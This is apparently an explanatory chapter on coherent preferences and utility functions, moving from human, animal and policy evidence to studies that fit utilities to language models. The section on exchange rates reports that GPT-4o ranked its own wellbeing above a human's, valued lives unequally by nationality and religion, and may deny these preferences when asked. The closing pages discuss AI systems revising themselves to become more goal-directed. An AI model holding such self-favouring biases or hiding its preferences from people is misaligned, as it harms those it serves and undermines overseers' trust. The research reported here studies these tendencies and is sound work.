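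Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds on a computer, each person divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one of the two accounts at random. Each person was paid for one round, at €0.25 for each point in the account picked.

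The average score was 0.881, close to Dora's. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley each made 50 choices and averaged 0.954. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older people 5.1 points below younger ones.

A high score doesn't mean someone chose well. A person who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive points when both accounts are equally likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and tested the two sets together. The average score fell to 0.733.

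Choi and colleagues also had wealth data for many of the households. Among 517 of them, household wealth was about 18% higher when the person who managed the money scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%, and adding income from earlier years barely changed the result. They conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. That is reasonable, but a correlation can't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer, and some of it may come from traits such as patience with forms and graphs, which would help with both savings and online experiments.

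The index also measures waste only if the choices come from one agent with fixed tastes. Asha and Ben, whose combined purchases changed when money moved between them, would score 114/120 = 0.95 as a pair, although neither wasted anything.

### Circular preferences or changing ones?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported the best-known evidence of circular preferences in 1969, using five gambles. The first gave a 7/24 chance of $5, the next an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on up to an 11/24 chance of $4. Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so people might ignore that difference and choose the larger prize. Between the first and the last, the difference is too large to ignore, so they might choose the last because it is more likely to win. Someone who chose this way would prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

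Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who seemed likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Each of the eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they picked more often, and found statistically significant cycles in five of the eight.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to inferring circular preferences from how often a person picks one option over another. They imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week at one of three places. Two thirds of the time, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Jim thinks her preferences are circular, but she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking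 is transitive on each day, even though her choices added up across days form a circle.

If someone has a transitive ranking at each moment, but the ranking can change, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. She fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, even though her choices look more sensible. Her first two preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, so she ought to pick A over C at least that often.

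Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to the data from Tversky's eight students and found one clear violation and one borderline case. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. One person failed the test on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody failed it on the third set, which had prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Chance alone would produce about as many failures. *Risky decision making* lists this experiment among several that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

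More recent work has again given Tversky some support. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data and four replications. They compared transitive models with models in which people weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize, which can produce cyclical preferences. In the three studies that had not screened their participants, the best-supported model for 19 of 77 people was one that failed both Tversky's test and the stricter one.

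In four of the studies, they or the original experimenters also used some of a person's choices to predict whether the rest would fail Tversky's test. A model that fails the test had strong support for 20 of the 29 people expected to fail, and for only 5 of the 31 expected to pass. Random changes of mind wouldn't separate people so well, so a minority of people probably have circular preferences over these gambles, though the gambles were designed to produce them.

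Transitivity at each moment isn't enough for a single utility function either. Jim's adviser has a good reason to change her ranking, because her walk has changed. Someone whose tastes drift could pay a penny to swap B for A in one mood, then pay another penny to swap back when the mood changes. A person with one utility function can also make variable choices because they save effort by not looking closely, as Ivan did with the court judgment.

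### People who say they don't know

Most of these experiments make people pick something, which hides any preferential gaps. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let 639 people report such gaps when comparing pairs of simple gambles, whose prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know.

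It is hard to give people a reason to answer honestly. If "I don't know" led to a coin toss, some people might choose it because they like coin tosses. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used the answers to estimate what each person liked, then paid some of them according to what the estimate implied for a pair of gambles they hadn't seen. The estimates left out questions people said they couldn't answer. Someone could still game this method, but people didn't seem to. Given two identical gambles, 93% ranked them equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

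About 39% of people said they didn't know at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Several details suggest that these answers were more than carelessness:

- People reported gaps between gambles that were very different from each other, and indifference between ones that were more alike.
- Telling people the exact probability of winning hardly changed the share who reported a gap, which was then 37%. So the trouble was mostly in their attitude to risk and not in their beliefs about the dictionary.
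- When the experimenters made some gambles deliberately complicated and left out some of the prizes, 76% reported a gap at least once.

The same people also faced the gambles without the option of saying they didn't know. About 4.0% of their choices then violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of their strict preferences when they had that option. Counting violations that involve indifference raises the second figure to 3.3%. They also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated. These reversals were most common on questions that other people had answered with "I don't know", which suggests that people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of. Random changes in taste could also explain some reversals.

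For simple gambles, then, complete preferences are a good approximation for most people most of the time. But money is an easy case because everyone has practice comparing sums of it. Choosing between a school and a research ship is harder, and these experiments give little evidence of how often people lack a preference in such cases.

### Trade-offs that people refuse to discuss

People sometimes object to the comparison itself. Robert, the hospital administrator, comes from an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000. In one version of the story, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another, he can save only one of two children. Tetlock called the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a life against money, and the second a tragic one, because it sets a life against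 another life.

The experimenters also varied how long Robert took to decide. Readers thought better of him for taking a long time to choose between two children, but worse of him if the choice was between a child and money. This was true even if he saved the child in the end, because his hesitation showed that he was willing to consider a price.

The experiment measured outrage at other people's decisions, so it doesn't show that anyone lacks an exchange rate between life and money. People who feel this outrage still drive to work and buy the cheaper car, accepting a small risk of death in exchange for something else. This suggests that their preferences aren't lexicographic, with life ranked above any amount of money. The outrage does help to explain why public officials may prefer not to state an exchange rate.

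### What governments pay to save a life

Tammy Tengs and her colleagues collected the prices that such decisions imply. In 1995 they published estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States, measured by cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The medians were:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
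| --- | --- |
| Medical treatment | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

A year later, Tengs and John Graham estimated how many early deaths resulted from this spread. They examined 185 measures for which they could find data on how widely the country used them. Together these measures cost about $21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. Tengs and Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures in the list could have prevented about 60,000 more.

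Some of the spread has causes other than inconsistent values. Rules on toxic substances also prevent illness and protect wildlife, and a cost per year of life leaves these benefits out. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the expensive environmental measures in the list had never come into force, so cancelling them would free no money. Companies pay for many safety rules, and a regulator that relaxes one can't send the savings to a hospital. Robert's two budgets had different shadow prices for the same reason. The 60,000 is therefore an estimate of what a single planner who controlled all the money could have gained, and no such planner existed. It is still evidence that the country didn't behave like one agent trying to save as many lives as possible.

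The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is meant to apply one standard when it decides which new treatments the National Health Service in England should fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year of life in full health is one QALY, and a year at half that quality is half a QALY. For about two decades NICE usually approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, the British government announced that this range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of an agreement with the United States on medicines.

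NICE also makes exceptions. It counts each QALY gained by people with severe illnesses as 1.2 or 1.7 QALYs, and it accepts £100,000 per QALY or more for some treatments of very rare diseases. A single utility function could include these differences if people do care more about helping those patients.

A harder question is whether the main range matches what the health service gives up, since money for a new drug has to come from other care, such as nursing or existing treatments. In 2015 Karl Claxton and his colleagues estimated from differences in spending between parts of England that the service gained one extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent at the margin. Government economists have used £15,000. Both figures are estimates of the inverse of the health budget's shadow price, in pounds per QALY.

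Suppose the service spends £1 million on a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY. Patients who take the drug gain about 33 QALYs, and if the £15,000 figure is right, other patients lose about 67. Under Robert's rule of equal marginal returns, the service should turn the drug down. Huseyin Naci and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated in 2024 that the drugs had produced 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion, and that spending the same money on existing care would have produced about 5 million.

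Drug companies reply that the marginal figure is uncertain, that drugs become cheaper when their patents expire, and that higher prices pay for research into future treatments. A government may also want to please a trading partner. These could all be reasons to pay more, but the government would then be buying something besides today's QALYs. Raising the range moves it further from the £15,000 figure, so the increase can be justified only by those other benefits or by evidence that the figure is too low.

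### Birds that go round in circles

Animals can make circular choices too. In 2001 the ecologist Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins in tubes, where they had to go further in, and so take more risk, to get more raisins. Many preferred one raisin to two a little further in, and two to three further still, but did not prefer one to three. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their stricter test to his data, four of the 12 birds violated it significantly.

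Evolution might be expected to remove such preferences if they waste food. But in 2014 the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that natural selection can favour intransitive choices when the options an animal has now may be there again later. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird has two days to collect two units of food, and will otherwise starve. Three kinds of food exist:

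| Food | Finds nothing | Finds 1 unit | Finds 2 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berries | 30% | 70% | never |
| Insects | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Fish | 64% | never | 36% |

The bird lives in a place that has only two of the three, and both are available on both days. On the second day it picks whichever gives the better chance of making up what it still needs. Its chances of survival then depend on how it starts:

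| Foods available | Chance of survival if it starts with the first | If it starts with the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berries, insects | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Insects, fish | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Berries, fish | 59.8% | 59.0% |

So on the first morning the bird does best to choose insects over berries, fish over insects, and berries over fish. The value of each food depends on what the bird can fall back on. One unit of insects is useful if there are berries the next day, because the bird then has a 70% chance of finding the last unit. If the alternative is fish, its best chance is only 50%.

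The bird maximises its chance of survival throughout and could easily rank the three places to live, but an observer who recorded only the first morning's choices would call it incoherent. The cycle disappears once the description of each option includes what comes with it, as with the traveller whose choice of city depended on where she had come from. This doesn't show that the jays were maximising their fitness, since a crude rule that usually works could produce the same behaviour.

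### Is there a scale of value in the brain?

Some animals keep to consistent rates. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad gave monkeys choices between varying amounts of different juices. A monkey might be equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, which gives an exchange rate of three to one. With three juices, the rates multiplied roughly as they should. If one drop of A was worth two of B, and one of B was worth two of C, then one of A was worth about four of C. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the eyes, became more active as the value of the offered or chosen juice rose, whichever juice it was.

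The neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that people have a similar common scale. They combined 13 brain-imaging studies of how people value different kinds of reward, such as food and money. The findings overlapped in one part of the lower front of the brain, where activity rose with how much a person valued the reward, whatever kind it was. On their account, the brain converts the values of different rewards into a single currency before it compares them. If so, a utility function would describe something inside the agent as well as its choices.

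Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against this in 2021. They accept that activity in these regions rises and falls with value, but value is correlated with many other things, such as how much attention an option attracts and what the animal is about to do. They also argue that an animal can learn to choose well without storing any values. If pressing the left lever brings juice, the animal can become more likely to press it again, just as Tomas could learn to turn left at the bridge without noting how long the journey takes. And people often seem to compare options feature by feature, as Tversky's students did, which requires no common scale.

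The monkeys' consistent rates fit either view, because they describe only what the monkeys chose. Offering new combinations would be a better test. An animal that stores values should trade sensibly between two foods it has never seen together, while one that has learned only which action to take in each familiar situation would have no basis for choosing. Even success would show only that the animal has some way of generalising. It could still compare juices on a common scale but compare food with safety in some other way.

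## Do language models have stable utilities and exchange rates?

Preferences are easier to test in language models than in monkeys or shoppers, because an experimenter can give a model the same choice thousands of times, reword it freely, and with some models see the exact probability of each answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Utility Engineering* to look for utility functions in 23 models.

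They collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two events and asked the model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

### Fitting utilities to answers

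Answers sometimes varied, so Mazeika and colleagues used a model of choice in which utilities are slightly random. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. Then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.5 and $10 has an average of −0.5, both with a variance of 0.5. The language model should then pick the kayak Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the answers, and the experimenters check them against answers they held back.

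The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These models also gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss.

The same trend appeared with lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to an option such as a 50% chance of $100 and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. This is a demanding test because the fitted scale, which comes from how often a model changes its answer, need not match von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which comes from choices between lotteries. The gap was also smaller in more capable models when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a Democratic victory in 2028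 with victories by particular candidates.

Larger models also seemed to assign utility to some situations based on what they lead to. In 20 small scenarios, their utilities for the starting points were more consistent with the chances of reaching each ending. The match was poor when the experimenters made the chances unrealistic, as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. They could also predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of large models. That suggests the utilities are more than a summary of the models' answers, though information can be present inside a model without causing its choices.

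### How many American lives for one Japanese life?

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as different numbers of lives saved in one country. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

On such a curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The exchange rate is how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. It compares two whole outcomes, whereas the household's rate for rice and beans applies to small trades between goods it already has.

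GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, treated about 10 American lives as equivalent to one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives as equivalent to one atheist's. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

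These rates are very sensitive to how much a model cares about numbers. Suppose two countries' curves have the same slope a, and one is higher by g. The exchange rate is then e^(g/a), so a rate of 10 to 1 requires g/a to be about 2.3. Take the variances from the kayak example:

| Slope a | Gap g | How often the model picks the favoured country when the numbers are equal | Exchange rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
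| 1 | 2.3 | 99% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 10 to 1 |

In the second row, the model only slightly favours one country. The exchange rate is extreme because the number of people saved barely affects its choices. A rate of 10 to 1 could therefore reflect a strong bias between countries or a weak response to the number saved, and these would call for different remedies.

The answer format may also affect the measured exchange rates. A model that must answer with one letter can't first write down that all lives count equally and then apply that principle. If a model normally reasons before it acts, rates from single-letter answers may be a poor guide to how it will act.

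Mazeika and colleagues also measured GPT-4o's exchange rates over time, by asking it to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in 1 to 60 months. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a dollar after n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) dollars now. People often discount the future this way too, and it can make them reverse their plans. If k is 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth only $958 now, so $1,000 today is better. But if both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 now and the $1,150 about $479, so the larger payment is better. An agent that always discounts from the present would plan to wait for the $1,150, then switch to the $1,000 when the year was up. Every choice in the experiment included a payment today, so it didn't test for this reversal.

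### Averages can hide cycles

The low rate of cycles is limited evidence of coherent preferences, because the 500 outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike and many triples have an obvious order. Tversky found cycles in people's choices by using gambles that were hard to tell apart.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used harder comparisons. They asked models which of two short descriptions of wrongdoing was worse. Each description violated a different one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, which gave 21 pairs of principles. They used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented the options in both orders, so each model gave 12 sets of answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning.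 The experimenters read the probabilities that each model gave to the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers.

They tested each of the 60 sets in three ways:

- In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the more likely answer for every pair.
- In 8 sets, the model also gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90%.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings, as they would for someone whose ranking is transitive at each moment but changes over time.

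The models' answers contained cycles in 24 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. Answers chosen by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking of seven options only about once in 400 sets, so the models' answers were far from random.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the cycles disappeared for four of the five models. The averages also fitted a mixture of rankings. The four models had nearly the same order, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match any of the model's own sets.

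A small example shows how this can happen. The table gives the probability of choosing the first option over the second:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Both sets are circular, but in opposite directions, so their average is transitive. Pooling the choices hides the circularity here, whereas with Jim's adviser it made transitive rankings look circular.

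Some of the variation may be reasonable, because the six severity levels describe different acts. A model might think serious disloyalty is worse than serious unfairness but rank the mild versions the other way. Human raters also chose which principle each description represents and how severe it is, and a model might disagree with them. But neither point explains why reversing the order of the two acts in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad.

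### Order effects and missing gaps

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated that the order of the options might affect a model's answer. They argue that a model forced to choose may express indifference by always picking "A". When GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, it picked the car in both orders at $1,000, "A" in both orders at $3,000, and the money in both orders at $10,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always pick A" into a 50% chance of each option. Across many models, utilities fitted to these averages predicted held-out answers much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

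This is a reasonable defence for close calls. Wasson and colleagues' pooled results don't refute it, because they average over severity as well as order. But the defence holds only if the model is indifferent, and it might have a preferential gap instead. An indifferent model would switch to the money if the offer rose from $3,000 to $3,100, while a model with a gap might still pick "A" in both orders. The next offer in the published example is $10,000, which is too large an increase to distinguish indifference from a gap.

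The fitted model can't represent a gap in preferences either, because it gives every outcome a single average utility and treats any remaining uncertainty as noise. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measure this by how confidently a model chooses. An agent that was exactly indifferent between all its options would satisfy the completeness axiom but score badly on this measure. A decisive answer is also weak evidence of complete preferences when the instructions forbid any other kind. Nielsen and Rigotti's human subjects could report gaps only because the experiment let them say they didn't know.

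Position can affect a model's choice even when the options are identical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one letter and without reasoning. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models gave nearly all the probability to one label. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a close choice between different ones.

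Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by swapping the labels and then found few cycles. When Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third 86% of the time. The other models did so at least 96% of the time. Random answers would give 50%. None of the models preferred a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. Portfolios described by two numbers are probably easier to rank than moral wrongs, which may explain why these models did so much better than the ones Wasson and colleagues tested.

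The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. (This differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.) Suppose a model picks portfolio A over B with odds of 2 to 1. Adding a portfolio C that is worse than both should not change the odds between A and B. Buchanan and Foster scored each comparison from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). A single comparison would score 0.122 if the odds changed about fifteenfold.

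Ivan's choices also depended on the menu when he could bet on a court case, but he had a good reason, because the bet made the judgment worth reading. A model has no such reason to change its choice when the extra option is a portfolio plainly worse than the others, since that portfolio gives it nothing useful to learn. Buchanan and Foster found that the extra option mostly changed how strongly a model favoured A or B, and would reverse the choice only when the two were close. Such a model might rank most portfolios consistently and still have unreliable exchange rates, because the size of the utility gap between two portfolios depends on how decisively the model chooses between them.

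### More of a good thing

A utility function should also predict choices between outcomes that weren't in the original list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse. Each outcome and its variations formed a seven-step scale, such as a recession ranging from very deep to very mild. People and another language model checked the scales, leaving 100. The experimenters compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times with the options in each order.

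If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other event, it should also prefer a mild recession to that event. So as an outcome gets better, the model should never choose it less often. Across 16 model versions, this held for an average of 59.5% of the seven-step sequences of improving outcomes. It held for 10.1% in GLM-4.5 with only its initial training on text, and for 80.1% in Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

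When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. The contradictions appeared only when they compared the steps with something else. For example, a model might prefer the mild recession to the moderate one, and the moderate one to an unrelated event, but prefer that event to the mild recession.

The test is strict, since one small dip in a sequence counts as a failure, and most sequences did rise overall. A rising curve explained about 93% of the variation in the average sequence. In another respect, the test is lenient. A model that makes the same choice at every step passes, because its sequence never falls. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also counted the sequences with a statistically significant trend. In this table, the first figure in each pair is without reasoning and the second is with it:

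| Model | Sequences that never fall | Sequences with a significant trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3%, 58.2% | 86.1%, 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1%, 74.3% | 82.3%, 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3%, 58.6% | 77.2%, 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9%, 74.0% | 89.6%, 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0%, 80.1% | 63.5%, 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5%, 70.7% | 79.1%, 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced contradictions in five of the six models, but it reduced the share of significant trends in all six. So part of the improvement may come from models sticking to one option however the other changes. That can be coherent, since a model that values saving a life above any salary should give the same answer at every salary. But it means the score partly measures how often the ladders affect a model's choices.

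Size helped less than reasoning did. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on the outputs of larger ones. Their results show that a good fit on a fixed list of outcomes doesn't guarantee consistent answers when the outcomes change slightly. They don't show that Mazeika and colleagues' trend was an error, since the two teams tested different models in different ways.

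Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average was 68% for ladders about life and species but only 38% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. The gap is suggestive, but it comes from only four ladders in the first category and three in the second.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Even consistent answers may depend on how the experimenter asks. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models disliked risk. To measure how much, they fitted the utility function

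V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. The estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second is better if β is below about 0.0056. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, would choose it, while Ministral 3, with 0.0114, would choose the safer one. An investor who left the decision to a model would get a different portfolio depending on which company made it.

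Tak and colleagues found almost no risk aversion in a small Qwen 3 model that reasoned before answering. It took a gamble whenever the expected prize was larger than the sure amount. It judged probabilities almost exactly and weighed losses about the same as gains, whereas people usually give losses more weight. The two experiments used different tasks, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

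The reasoning model differed from people in more than how carefully it chose. People usually value something more once they own it, but this model valued it less. It also almost always preferred a gamble with known 50-50 odds to one with unknown odds, a preference that people often share but less uniformly. If an agent prefers the known odds whichever side of the unknown gamble wins, its choices don't fit any probabilities it could assign to the two sides.

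A few words in the prompt could sharply change the model's attitude to risk. When prompted to be afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, and when prompted to be angry, it accepted some with a lower expected value than the sure amount. A utility function fitted to its choices under the neutral prompt would have predicted neither result. We can still describe the model as having a different utility function for each mood, but the function then depends on the prompt as well as the model.

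Training can change these preferences more permanently. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) toward a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on portfolios it hadn't seen. When the target was 0.0001, they measured 0.000087. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played the citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. So a developer can give a model a chosen set of preferences, at least over a narrow range of questions.

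### From answers to conduct

All the results above concern stated choices that were never carried out, such as a model saying that it would rather have a kayak than $10. Mazeika and colleagues also asked some open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these choices were also only stated.

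Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They fitted utilities to seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The questions covered government policies and saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model on every subject.

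They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

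The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), with ties excluded and each combination of model, task and subject weighted equally. This is consistent with no effect or a small one. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. Offering a preferred outcome also didn't improve the work compared with offering nothing.

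The models could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt and had the judges compare the results:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | Clear improvements, out of 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A more preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

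This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fitted utilities guide everything a model does. A utility maximiser would do its best whenever winning led to something it liked, unless effort lowered its utility, in which case it would try harder for outcomes it liked more. These models did neither. An appeal for effort improved their work even when the prize was already funding for treatment at a children's hospital, so they had not been doing their best without it.

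The models might not have believed that the sponsor was real, and a person with that doubt wouldn't work harder for a better prize. But the models did produce worse work when winning would fund something harmful. With outright refusals excluded, those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for a competition that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training more than a general habit of weighing outcomes.

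Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's ranking of charities may therefore help to predict which one it recommends, even if it writes no better when the charity it ranks highest would benefit.

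## Do incoherent agents become more coherent?

Larger language models gave fewer circular answers than smaller ones in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, but that trend doesn't explain what removed the circles or whether the remaining ones will go too. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three things that could make agents more coherent:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and revises them.
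- The agent's makers, or a selection process such as training, favour more coherent versions of it.
- Coherent agents do better in competition with incoherent ones, perhaps by exploiting them.

### Agents that revise themselves

Omohundro expected AI systems to make themselves coherent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) summarises the argument roughly as follows. An AI system consists of code, so it can modify itself more easily than a person can. It also has a reason to remove any preferences that would let others exploit it, so we should expect it to remove them. Bales himself isn't sure that we should expect this.

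AI Impacts lists what must be true for an agent to become more coherent. Nadia, who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, would have to notice that her preferences form a circle. The likely loss would have to be large enough to justify the effort of checking, and often it isn't. She would also have to see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change what she wants, which many smokers fail to do.

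Shah's utility function over histories fits anything an agent does, but Grace argues that an agent can still be under pressure to become more coherent, because its coherence depends on what it wants as well as what it does. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

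Her more realistic example is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will come only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, can't attend the morning classes, and could have had the basic membership for $5. Some utility function over histories fits these purchases. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

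Grace argues that such changes would usually make an agent more goal-directed, so that it steers more reliably towards certain outcomes. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans wastes effort undoing its own work, and would get further with any one of them. The revised agent would probably also want much the same things as before. If it used to trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. Both changes are compatible with coherence, so Grace's claim is about which changes are probable.

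She doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices. If a system has nothing like preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways, it may have no conflict to resolve.

### Why would Nadia call it a loss?

Grace also doubts whether an incoherent agent should want to change by its own lights. Nadia starts with a mushroom slice and ends with a mushroom slice and a penny less. We call this a loss because she would rather have the penny. But she also considers every swap an improvement, so her preferences also support calling it a gain. To see the trades as wasteful, she has to trust her comparison of the start with the end and distrust at least one of the comparisons in between.

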